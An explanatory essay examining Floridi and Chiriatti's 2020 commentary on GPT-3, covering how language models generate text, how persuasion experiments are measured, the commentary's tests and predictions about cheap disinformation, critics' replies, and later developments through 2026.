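# Fluent, persuasive text from language models: Floridi and Chiriatti's argument about GPT-3 and the evidence since

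## Language models, GPT-3 and how persuasion is measured

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI opened to selected users in June 2020, drew more press coverage than any other AI news that year. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Massimo Chiriatti, a manager at IBM Italy, soon argued in a commentary titled *GPT‑3* (2020) that it mattered because it could mass-produce good text cheaply, and they expected disinformation to increase as a result. They did not measure whether such text persuades anyone, but researchers have since tried to. Understanding that research requires some knowledge of how these programs write and how experiments measure changes in opinion.

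### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of language such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. The user supplies a starting text, called the prompt. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-3) a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

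If the prompt is "The ferry was late because of the", the model might give "fog" a probability of 0.30, "weather" 0.25, "strike" 0.05 and "cheese" close to zero (these numbers are invented). If the model draws "fog", that word is added to the prompt for the next draw, and words about visibility and harbours become more likely. If it draws "strike" instead, the passage will probably go on to discuss crews and pay.

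The same prompt therefore gives a different text nearly every time. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated in the light of everything before it:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If a model gives each of twenty successive tokens a probability of 0.3, the chance of it generating that exact sequence is about one in 29 billion. So someone who wants a thousand differently worded versions of one message only has to run the model a thousand times.

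The probabilities come from training, which adjusts a great many values in the model, called parameters. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in an existing text, then adjusts the parameters to give that token a slightly higher probability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and a second, more selective web collection.

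This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. In *GPT-3*, a review of the model's commercial uses, Dale (2020) called the model an "unreliable narrator", a term from literary criticism. The model often answers questions correctly, because correct answers are common in the text it learned from, but a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell when it is wrong.

### GPT-2 held back, GPT-3 rented out

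OpenAI expressed public concern about fluent text before GPT-3 existed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords and similar information). OpenAI then released increasingly large versions over nine months, so that outsiders had time to study each one before the next. Dale recounts that many critics saw the talk of danger as a way to get attention.

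When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI counted that small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release.

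GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. This time OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and allowed outsiders to apply to use it through an API, which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive text. OpenAI (2020) reviewed each product before it could go live, and promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. When it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications for access. Floridi and Chiriatti were among those given access.

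GPT-3's text was cheap to produce. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or a few cents' worth. The leaked 2020 prices that Dale reports were higher because they had to cover more than electricity. For $100 a month, a customer got two million tokens, which is about seven cents per thousand words at roughly three words to four tokens.

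Some of the excitement was about versatility. Earlier systems usually needed thousands of examples and separate training for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could describe the task in the prompt or include a few worked examples. For example, if a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English word, the most likely continuation is that word's French translation. The rest of the excitement was about style. Heaven (2020) reported in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* that the artist Mario Klingemann had got GPT-3 to write a pastiche of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome about Twitter by supplying a title, Jerome's name and the word "It".

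Samples like this one should be read with some caution, because people share the good ones. Dale points out that many of the celebrated outputs were the best of several attempts. He cites the writer Gwern Branwen's estimate that one had to read about five samples of GPT-3's fiction to find one worth showing, compared with 100 for GPT-2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hype "way too much".

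The best-known sample of GPT-3's writing was an opinion piece combined from several drafts, which the *Guardian* published on 8 September 2020 under a headline saying that a robot had written all of it. *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) describes how it was made. Liam Porr, a computer science student, generated eight drafts from a prompt that asked for 500 words in simple language on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and supplied an introduction for GPT-3 to continue. The editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, combined the passages that seemed most thought-provoking. A note under the article disclosed this, but the *Guardian* did not publish the drafts.

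Critics were scathing. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that readers could not judge whether the model or the editors deserved the credit. Fontanella-Khan answered that newspapers cut and rearrange the work of human writers too. The critics are right if the article is meant to show how well GPT-3 wrote unaided. But it is a fair example of what a person could get from the model with some selection and cutting, which a propagandist could also do. The prompt had fixed the article's conclusion in advance, so the position taken in such a text reveals little about the model.

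### From continuing text to following instructions

The 2020 version of GPT-3 only continued text, even when that text was a request. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a random web page could well follow that pattern. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that could take the shape of many different agents, with no apparent goals of its own beyond completing text.

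Companies now add post-training, which is further training that shapes how a model behaves. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
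2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The researchers then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the answers of a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. The procedure used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the original training, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had. OpenAI made these models the default for its customers in January 2022. Later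 that year it released ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a conversational sibling of InstructGPT.

The change matters especially for disinformation. In 2020, Brown and colleagues reasoned that a social media bot producing nonsense even 1% of the time would still need a person to read everything it wrote, which limited how far an operation could grow. More dependable models weaken that limit. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that models better at following instructions may also be better at following harmful ones, unless their makers train them to refuse.

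As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They hold long conversations and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI, so the fluency that startled readers in 2020 is now ordinary.

### Persuasion and how experiments measure it

None of the early figures measures persuasion. A reader can find a text credible without changing their opinion. People shared the *Guardian* article more than 46,000 times, but they didn't necessarily agree with it, and many were probably just curious about a robot's essay.

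Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, whereas honest persuasion offers reasons they can inspect. For example, a letter to residents in favour of a new bus lane might cite the street's real accident figures, which residents can look up and weigh for themselves. If the writer invents the figures or pretends to be a bereaved neighbour, that is manipulation. Both letters might change opinion by the same amount, so researchers cannot tell them apart by measuring opinion alone. They also have to check whether the claims were true and whether the writer hid anything that mattered.

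To measure the movement itself, researchers run a randomised experiment. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town rate their agreement with a statement, "Drivers should pay to enter the town centre", from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely). A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. One group reads an argument for the charge. The control group reads something unrelated of about the same length. Everyone then rates the statement again, with these invented results:

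| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Control | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The attitude shift is the first group's 7 points minus the control group's 2, or 5 points. People's answers drift a little when they answer the same question twice, and the control group measures that drift. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because, with enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, driving habits and everything else, so the argument is the only systematic difference between them.

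A shift of 5 points is a change in the average, so it does not mean that 5% of the readers changed sides. Every reader might have moved up by 5 points, or one in ten by 50 points while the others stayed put. Some may even have moved the other way. These cases all produce the same average but could have very different consequences for a referendum.

Studies that use other scales, such as 1 to 7, often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and the effect is the difference between the groups divided by that spread. If the standard deviation in the town is 25 points, the 5-point shift is an effect of 0.2, and an effect of 0.1 would be 2.5 points. An effect of 0.1 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 54% of it, and a randomly chosen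 reader would be more favourable than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53 times in 100.

Researchers need large samples to detect small effects. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing only the final answers gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way on the difference. A measured shift of 5 points would then be compatible with a true shift anywhere from 2 to 8, and a shift of 2.5 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group. Asking the question before as well as after lets them allow for where each person started. If the first and second answers have a strong correlation, such as 0.8, the margin shrinks from about 3 points to about 2. But people who have just stated an opinion may want to stick to it, or may guess what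 the researchers hope to find. Some experiments therefore ask only afterwards and recruit more people.

What a result means depends on the control group. If the control group reads nothing relevant, a difference in opinion between the groups shows that the text persuades. When the control group instead reads an argument by a human writer, the comparison shows only whether the machine did better or worse, and finding no difference could mean that both texts worked equally well or that neither worked. Timing matters too, since an opinion that shifts straight after reading may have shifted back a month later. Agreement on a screen also may not lead to a vote, a donation or a signature. To get closer to measuring such actions, researchers can run a field experiment, a randomised trial in which people encounter the message during their ordinary activities.

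## What Floridi and Chiriatti argued in 2020

Floridi and Chiriatti dated their commentary 1 November 2020, about five months after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to its first users. In 14 pages, they argue that a machine can write well without being intelligent, then forecast what will happen once good writing costs almost nothing. The forecast does not depend on the philosophical argument, because cheap, fluent disinformation would be a problem whether or not the program that wrote it understood it. But the philosophical argument comes first, and it explains how they could dismiss GPT-3's intelligence while taking its effects seriously.

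### The mown lawn

Floridi and Chiriatti imagine a lawn that was mown by either a woman called Alice or a robotic mower called Ambrogio. The two differ in their bodies, in how they process information and in how they behave, but a neighbour who sees only the short grass cannot infer with certainty which of them cut it. Floridi and Chiriatti ask whether the same is true of written answers, or whether a reader can tell from an answer if a person or a machine gave it.

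Floridi and Chiriatti take the idea of reversibility from computing. A NOT gate, a circuit that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is reversible because the output is enough to work out the input. An exclusive-or gate takes two inputs and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It is not reversible because an output of 1 could come from 0 and 1 or from 1 and 0.

They connect this with a principle known as Leibniz's law, or the identity of indiscernibles, which holds that if x and y have all the same properties, they are the same thing:

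∀x∀y(∀F(Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y)

Here F stands for any property. For the questions, the principle is best applied to the answers, not to whoever gave them. If a person and a machine both reply "Paris", the two replies are the same text, even though their sources differ.

Floridi and Chiriatti call a question irreversible if its answer does not reveal whether a person or a machine gave it. Their three examples are what 2 + 2 makes, what the capital of France is, and whether the respondent likes ice cream. Even a wrong answer does not help, presumably because people make mistakes too. Other questions, such as how many feet fit in a shoe or what one can do with a shoe, require some understanding of meaning and context, and perhaps some experience of the world. In 2020, they thought the answers to these "semantic questions" could still give a machine away, and they called the word "still" an essential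 qualification.

### A test that a machine can only fail

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes. Floridi and Chiriatti consider this prediction wrong. In 2020 the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the game, still went to what they call the least unsuccessful program, and they consider the winners little better than refined versions of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

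The Turing test also depends on asking the right questions. Floridi had judged Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some people said had passed the test in 2014, and he thought some of the humans had done worse than the machine. A BBC journalist asked the chatbot whether it believed in God and whether it liked ice cream. These are yes-or-no questions, so a program could answer them as well as a person by tossing a coin.

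Floridi and Chiriatti accept that semantic questions may also stop distinguishing machines from people, partly because people keep adapting the world to what computers can do. Even then, they argue, the game could only show that a machine is not intelligent, because passing is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Ambrogio can leave the lawn exactly as Alice would without being like her in any other way.

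Floridi and Chiriatti treat a silly answer as evidence against a model's intelligence but don't treat a good answer as evidence for it, so no improvement in a model's writing could change their verdict. Their claim about semantic questions is much easier to refute, because a better model could show that it is out of date.

### Decoupling

Floridi and Chiriatti describe GPT-3's success without intelligence as a case of decoupling, an idea Floridi (2017) set out in *Digital's Cleaving Power and Its Consequences*. He claimed that digital technology separates things that people had always taken to be inseparable, and joins others. For example, being located somewhere and being present there used to go together, but now someone can sit in a coffee shop and be present to other people on Facebook. On this account, AI separates success at solving problems from any need to be intelligent.

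Floridi starts from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the founding document of AI as a field. It defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human behaved like that. He stresses the "if". A person who took an efficient route to a lake and cleared obstacles on the way might deserve some credit for intelligence, but he argues that it would be superstitious to conclude that a river doing the same is intelligent. He also compares AI to a dishwasher, which does not clean dishes as he does but leaves them just as clean, or cleaner. AI, he writes, is "not about reproducing human intelligence, it is about doing without it". He says his phone became much better than him at chess because people programmed it to play without waiting for real artificial intelligence.

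The decoupling thesis sets no upper limit on what machines will do. Floridi and Chiriatti call this an entirely open question that depends on human ingenuity, scientific discoveries and the supply of good data. They add that "what computers cannot do" was never a convincing title for a publication. They were therefore not predicting that language models would stay weak, and the impressive achievements of later models do not by themselves refute the thesis, although they may make it harder to believe.

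Floridi has kept to this position. Writing about ChatGPT in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) described a new kind of agent that acts successfully, and even improves its behaviour through training, without having to understand anything. Some of the output impressed him more than it had in 2020, and he judged ChatGPT's summary of the *Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student's. But he still denied that language models think, reason or understand. In June 2025, Public Seminar (2025) introduced an interview with him by saying that solving a puzzle is still not the same as understanding it.

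### An overturned carriage and a sonnet

To show how well GPT-3 wrote, Floridi and Chiriatti gave it the opening sentence of *Sanditon*, Jane Austen's unfinished novel. In that sentence, a carriage overturns. Austen goes on to make light of the accident. The carriage had been moving slowly, and a passenger notices his sprained foot only while he is telling off the driver and congratulating his wife and himself. In GPT-3's version, the accident had different effects. Floridi and Chiriatti thought this reasonable, because someone who knows only that a carriage has overturned might expect injuries. They added that a more detailed prompt gets a better result.

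They also gave GPT-3 the first four lines of "Tanto gentile e tanto onesta pare", Dante's famous sonnet about Beatrice, and let it continue in Italian. They found its Italian impressive for a model that had probably learned mostly from English. They then returned to a claim Geoffrey Jefferson made in 1949, which Turing had quoted, that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Floridi and Chiriatti took Jefferson to be talking about how a sonnet gets written, and on that reading GPT-3 did not meet his requirement by producing the verses.

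These two samples are the only evidence of literary quality that Floridi and Chiriatti produced themselves. They picked the openings and judged the results. No reader compared GPT-3's *Sanditon* with a human novelist's continuation or tried to guess which was which.

### Three tests

They then ran three short tests, the first in arithmetic. GPT-3 correctly solved x + 4 = 10, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it answered 50000 instead of 60000. Floridi and Chiriatti attributed the error to the model's reliance on statistical patterns, and recommended that people use the calculator on their phone.

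For the second test they asked GPT-3 one of their semantic questions, "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?" GPT-3 did not answer it. *Imitating Imitation*, an online reply to the commentary, transcribes the output, a short dialogue in which a boy says he doesn't know and a man tells him the answer is ten. The boy asks how many inches are in a yard, and the man says ten again. The boy then asks why, in that case, anyone is asking him about feet and shoes. Floridi and Chiriatti call this irrelevant language and take it as evidence that GPT-3 can associate words but does not grasp what they mean.

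The third test concerned ethics. They asked GPT-3 what it thought about Black people, and it produced what reads like an interview with a man who holds racist views and defends using racist language. They thought the model had learned from human texts and was reflecting "some of humanity's worst tendencies". They also tried some prompts about stereotypes and reported that GPT-3's answers regularly seemed to endorse them, but gave no count. They expected to find gender bias too, but did not test for it.

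The tests are better as illustrations than as measurements. *Imitating Imitation* notes that the commentary does not report how often GPT-3 gave such answers or what settings it was running on, and disputes how Floridi and Chiriatti read the outputs. Their own reasoning also limits what two of the three tests can show. Arithmetic is one of their examples of an irreversible question, where even a wrong answer does not identify the source, and they joke that many human beings would have passed the "racist Turing Test". By their own standard, only the shoe prompt could reveal a machine, and they report a single answer to it.

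Floridi and Chiriatti nevertheless concluded firmly that GPT-3, though an extraordinary piece of technology, is as intelligent, conscious and perceptive as "an old typewriter". In support, they cited Heaven's July 2020 article, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which attributed the model's versatility to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". They wrote that anyone who saw GPT-3 as the beginnings of general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any kind of task, was indulging in "uninformed science fiction".

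Floridi and Chiriatti knew that other philosophers disagreed, and they cite in a footnote *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays from July 2020. In his essay there, David Chalmers agreed that GPT-3's training was mindless, since it only analyses the statistics of language. But he argued that doing this really well requires some capacities of general intelligence, and that GPT-3 was showing glimmers of them. He therefore saw a possible "mindless path" to general AI, which Floridi and Chiriatti ruled out.

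### What they expected to happen

Floridi and Chiriatti said that GPT-3 writes better than many people. They called its arrival the biggest change to writing since the word processor, because companies could now mass-produce good, cheap "semantic artefacts", such as translations, minutes, manuals, news articles and recipes.

Floridi and Chiriatti also expected writers to have less work, and noted that Microsoft had announced in May 2020 that it would replace dozens of journalists on its MSN news site with automatic systems. They predicted that writers who kept their jobs would need to be good at "prompt & collate" instead of cut and paste. These writers would have to write prompts that get good results and then combine the best parts of several outputs, as the *Guardian*'s editor had done with GPT-3's eight drafts. Floridi and Chiriatti thought this would still take a lot of human intelligence.

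The predictions that matter most for readers and for public debate are these:

1. Readers will have to get used to not knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Most will probably not notice or mind, just as nobody cares who washed the dishes. Some texts may even improve, such as the badly translated manuals that come with consumer products.
2. The amount of text will soar as the cost of producing it becomes negligible, as with plastic objects. Much of the new text will be "semantic garbage", from cheap novels to articles in predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee. If people can get text by pushing a key, they will publish it.
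3. Online advertising will take advantage. Clickbait, which is content designed mainly to attract clicks, will gain from prose that software can write cheaply and quickly and target automatically at the reader.
4. Disinformation may get a boost as well, because it will be easier to lie or mislead "very credibly".
5. Polarisation is likely to increase, and so are filter bubbles, in which people mostly see material that suits the views they already hold. The reason given is that software can tailor texts to each reader's tastes and intellectual abilities.
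6. Gullible people will let a text generator have the last word, much as they already put existential questions to Google.

Floridi and Chiriatti were more confident in some of these predictions than in others. They stated outright that text will multiply, but wrote only that disinformation "may" get a boost and that polarisation is "likely" to grow. Some predictions also depend on more conditions than others. The second requires little more than a low price and a few people willing to publish rubbish. For the fifth to come true, someone has to find it worthwhile to tailor political text, the text has to reach its intended readers, and it has to push them further apart than what they would have read otherwise.

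The first prediction contains two separate claims, since readers might be unable to recognise machine text and still mind when they find out. The fourth is only about how easy it will be to write credible lies, which may still go unread or persuade nobody.

They also thought that tools like GPT-3 would help analysts find patterns in huge amounts of data, and that chatbots could improve relations between companies and their customers.

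### Style as the source of credibility

Floridi and Chiriatti suggest in a short aside that machine-written lies would be more credible because of their style and choice of words. Clumsy phrasing often exposes a fake bank letter, for instance, and a fluent model removes that clue. This explanation is plausible, but it covers only how a text is written. It leaves open whether a model can find better arguments than a human propagandist, or answer a doubtful reader's objections one by one, which a fixed text cannot do. Floridi and Chiriatti's only other suggestion about how text might gain influence is tailoring.

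For the danger of disinformation, Floridi and Chiriatti cite one study, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020). Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who worked at a centre for research on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested whether GPT-3 could imitate the kinds of writing found in violent extremist movements. OpenAI had given them access to the model through its programme for academics. They report the first or second output for each prompt to avoid selecting the most alarming ones.

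They found that GPT-3 produced ideologically consistent text with far less preparation than GPT-2, which had taken them 10 to 12 hours to train for a similar purpose. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong, and worried more about a future copy of the model without any. They thought extremists could use such a copy to fill online forums with synthetic conversation and make a small movement look large.

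McGuffie and Newhouse judged the texts themselves, by comparing them with features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity. They did not test whether the texts convinced readers. They acknowledged this in their conclusion and recommended a survey to find out how believable and effective such content is. They also noted that it might work less well than they feared, because extremists tend to be deeply suspicious of outsiders and may come to distrust text from unknown sources.

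Floridi and Chiriatti warned that machines would make lies more credible, but neither they nor the two researchers whose study they cited had measured anyone's belief. Both pairs had shown that GPT-3 could quickly produce fluent text in a style of the user's choosing, and that the user needed little skill. This is good evidence about the supply of such text, but its effect on readers was an expectation worth testing.

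### The remedies they proposed

Floridi and Chiriatti deal with remedies in a single paragraph near the end. They propose that:

- people become more intelligent and critical, with a better "digital culture" that starts at home, at school and at work;
- humans and machines take on tasks that complement each other;
- companies revise their business models, since advertising is "mostly a waste of resources";
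- writers and publishers draw clear boundaries between human and machine contributions where necessary, as a restorer leaves the repairs to an ancient vase visible;
- societies find new ways to allocate responsibility for texts, much as they developed copyright law when copying became easy.

These proposals are more an outline of a policy than a full one. Floridi and Chiriatti do not explain who would enforce the boundaries or how a publisher could check them, and they did not test any of the remedies. The vase comparison also fits poorly with their first prediction. A visible repair is useful to people who care which parts are original, but Floridi and Chiriatti expected most readers not to care who had written a text. Perhaps both are right for different kinds of text. Few people need to know who wrote the instructions for a toaster, but it matters a great deal who wrote a supposed eyewitness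 report.

Floridi and Chiriatti end their commentary with a joking notice that it contains "100% pure human semantics" and no added software. Readers had to take their word for it, since by their own argument a finished text does not always show who wrote it.

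## Philosophical objections and replies

Floridi and Chiriatti's critics mostly shared their worry about text that costs little to produce. They disputed the paper's earlier argument, especially the three tests it used to conclude that GPT-3 was as intelligent as an old typewriter.

### What the three tests missed

Brown and colleagues had already reported the arithmetic weakness that Floridi and Chiriatti found in GPT-3. The model's accuracy fell as numbers got longer. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, but only about 25% of four-digit sums and 10% of five-digit ones. Blunt, in the online reply *Imitating Imitation*, objects that Floridi and Chiriatti chose a problem from the range where OpenAI had documented failure and ignored the range where the model did well.

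The three-digit results are harder to explain if GPT-3 only repeated what it had read. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and the training text contained no complete list of them with answers. Brown and colleagues searched that text for 2,000 of the subtraction problems and found only two with an answer. The model must have learned something that carried over to new problems, although it had no built-in calculator. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about 10% of three-digit problems right, so the skill seems to have appeared quite suddenly as the model grew.

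Blunt thinks this may hint at future developments, and borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If extra computing power keeps bringing new skills, recalcitrance is low and general AI could arrive quickly. Blunt admits that three-digit sums are far from proving this. But GPT-3, unlike a pocket calculator, was not designed to add. Even if it adds without understanding, as a calculator does, its ability to add casts doubt on Floridi and Chiriatti's remark that it "does not do what it is not supposed to do".

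The shoe test had a more mundane flaw, which was that the published prompt ended with a closing quotation mark but had no opening one. On the web, such a mark usually belongs to a story or a news report, so a program that continues text will probably produce more dialogue. GPT-3 did, and Blunt thinks the result was not irrelevant, since the boy's question about inches in a yard may be a pun on "feet" and "yard".

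Blunt had no access to GPT-3 and tried the prompt on the smaller GPT-2. With the stray mark in place, GPT-2 produced fragments of dialogue about shoes. When Blunt put "Question:" before the sentence and "Answer:" after it, GPT-2's first output was "One", attributed to the journalist H. L. Mencken. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-3, but two critics who published a reply in 2022 tested GPT-3 itself and found that "one" became its most probable continuation once the prompt made clear that they wanted an answer.

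Floridi and Chiriatti did not report some of their settings, including the temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours the most probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45. Higher temperatures therefore produce unlikely tokens more often, so a reader who does not know the temperature cannot tell whether an odd answer was typical.

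The prompt about Black people had the same stray quotation mark, and GPT-3 again continued it as a report, this time of an interview with a racist man. Journalists and police officers also write such reports, so Blunt denies that the model was giving its own opinion. Blunt accepts that GPT-3 can produce vile text and cites more systematic studies of its biases. Floridi and Chiriatti were probably right about the bias, but one output could not show it.

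### Evidence about the source comes in degrees

Floridi and Chiriatti wrote that nobody can infer "with full certainty" who mowed the lawn. Blunt replies that observation never gives full certainty, so by this standard only logical and mathematical operations, such as the NOT gate, could be reversible. Earlier questions in a prompt can also easily steer the model's answer. Blunt gave GPT-2 two silly questions, each with the answer "One", and then asked the question about the shoe. GPT-2 answered "One", and then gave one as the number of legs on a giraffe.

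The critics of 2022 proposed treating the question of whether a respondent is human as one of probability. They borrowed from item response theory, which psychologists use to infer a hidden trait, such as an ability, from a person's answers. Here the trait is being human, and even answers to yes-or-no questions can be evidence of it. In 1957 Salvador Dalí appeared on the television game *What's My Line?*, where a blindfolded panel had to guess his occupation. He said yes to so many questions that one panellist asked whether he was a human being.

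Suppose an interrogator starts out thinking that a person and a machine are equally likely. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) / [P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(answer | human) is the chance that a person would give that answer. The starting probabilities are both one half and cancel out. The figures below are invented:

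| Machine | Answer received | Chance from a person | Chance from the machine | Probability that a person answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | "One" foot fits in a shoe | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Weak model | "Ten" feet fit in a shoe | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Weak model | 50000, for x + 40000 = 100000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Model that answers as people do | "One" foot fits in a shoe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
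| Model that answers as people do | 50000, for x + 40000 = 100000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The wrong sum is the strongest clue in the table, although Floridi and Chiriatti thought that even a wrong answer to such a question would not help. People also make arithmetic mistakes, but different ones, and most would find the trailing zeros easy. If a model answered exactly as people do, the interrogator would stay at 50% whatever the answer.

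Several weak clues can add up. If three independent answers are each twice as likely to come from a person as from a model, they turn even odds that the respondent is human into 8 to 1, or 89%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one respondent in ten is human, the answer "one" in the first row of the table gives a 0.64 probability that the respondent is human, instead of 0.94.

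An interrogator choosing a question wants one that people and machines answer very differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference:

D = Σ P(answer | human) × log₂[P(answer | human) / P(answer | machine)]

The sum runs over all possible answers and is measured in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. If the only categories are "one", "ten" and "anything else", and the respondent is in fact a person, the shoe question provides about 2.8 bits of evidence against the weak model and none against the humanlike model.

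On this account, answering too well can also reveal a machine. A respondent who correctly answers one obscure trivia question after another is probably not a person, and the 2022 critics expected trivia to expose future models better than trick questions would. They made an exception for models whose memory a developer might limit on purpose. A user can get the same effect more easily by telling a modern model to say it doesn't know the answers.

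### Plausible falsehoods

The same critics rejected the common claim that GPT-3 could handle grammar but not meaning. GPT-3's vocabulary allows more possible texts of 18 tokens than there are atoms in the universe, so no model could store a separate probability for each. Training therefore has to compress the text by finding regularities, many of which involve meaning. For example, many documents exist in two languages, and a program that learns to predict them can learn which words are translations of each other.

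Compression works better for skills than for facts, because a short rule can cover any number of sums but no rule gives a politician's birthplace. For example, the British politician John Prescott was born in Prestatyn in 1938. GPT-3 gave his birthplace as Hull, where he had studied and later became a member of parliament, and got the year slightly wrong. It had retained the kind of place that would appear in a biography of Prescott, but not his actual birthplace.

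The critics thought no prompt could reliably make GPT-3 answer truthfully. An instruction to answer truthfully is only more text, and in a detective novel the truthful answer is the one that fits the story. GPT-3's training text mixed fact with fiction and error, and nothing in the training tied the word "truth" to the actual world. Training therefore favoured plausible continuations, whether or not they were true.

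Plausible errors are hard to catch. In experiments two psychologists published in 1981, more than half of the participants answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although most knew that the story is about Noah. People check a claim against what they already believe and also consider who is making it. An error that closely resembles the truth can seem to fit what they believe, and if a journalist publishes a machine's draft under their own name, readers will judge the source by the journalist. The critics concluded that machine text could pollute the information supply without anyone intending to deceive, and that later models would learn from the polluted text. They called this the modal drift hypothesis, because the record drifts from what happened towards what might have happened.

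They expected later models to have the same problem, and they were partly right. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, report that post-training raised GPT-4's score from about 29% to 59% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully or repeats false beliefs. Training can therefore encourage truthful answers. Companies can also connect a model to something outside its text, such as a program that checks proofs, in which case the comparison with a detective novel no longer applies. But a score of 59% still leaves many errors, and readers may check less carefully for mistakes when a model is usually right.

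### The three tests in 2026

Mathematics has changed the most since 2020, and GPT-3's failure to subtract 40000 from 100000 is now of only historical interest. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows, rather than in a conventional paper. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified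 every step. The same week's news included a solution by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

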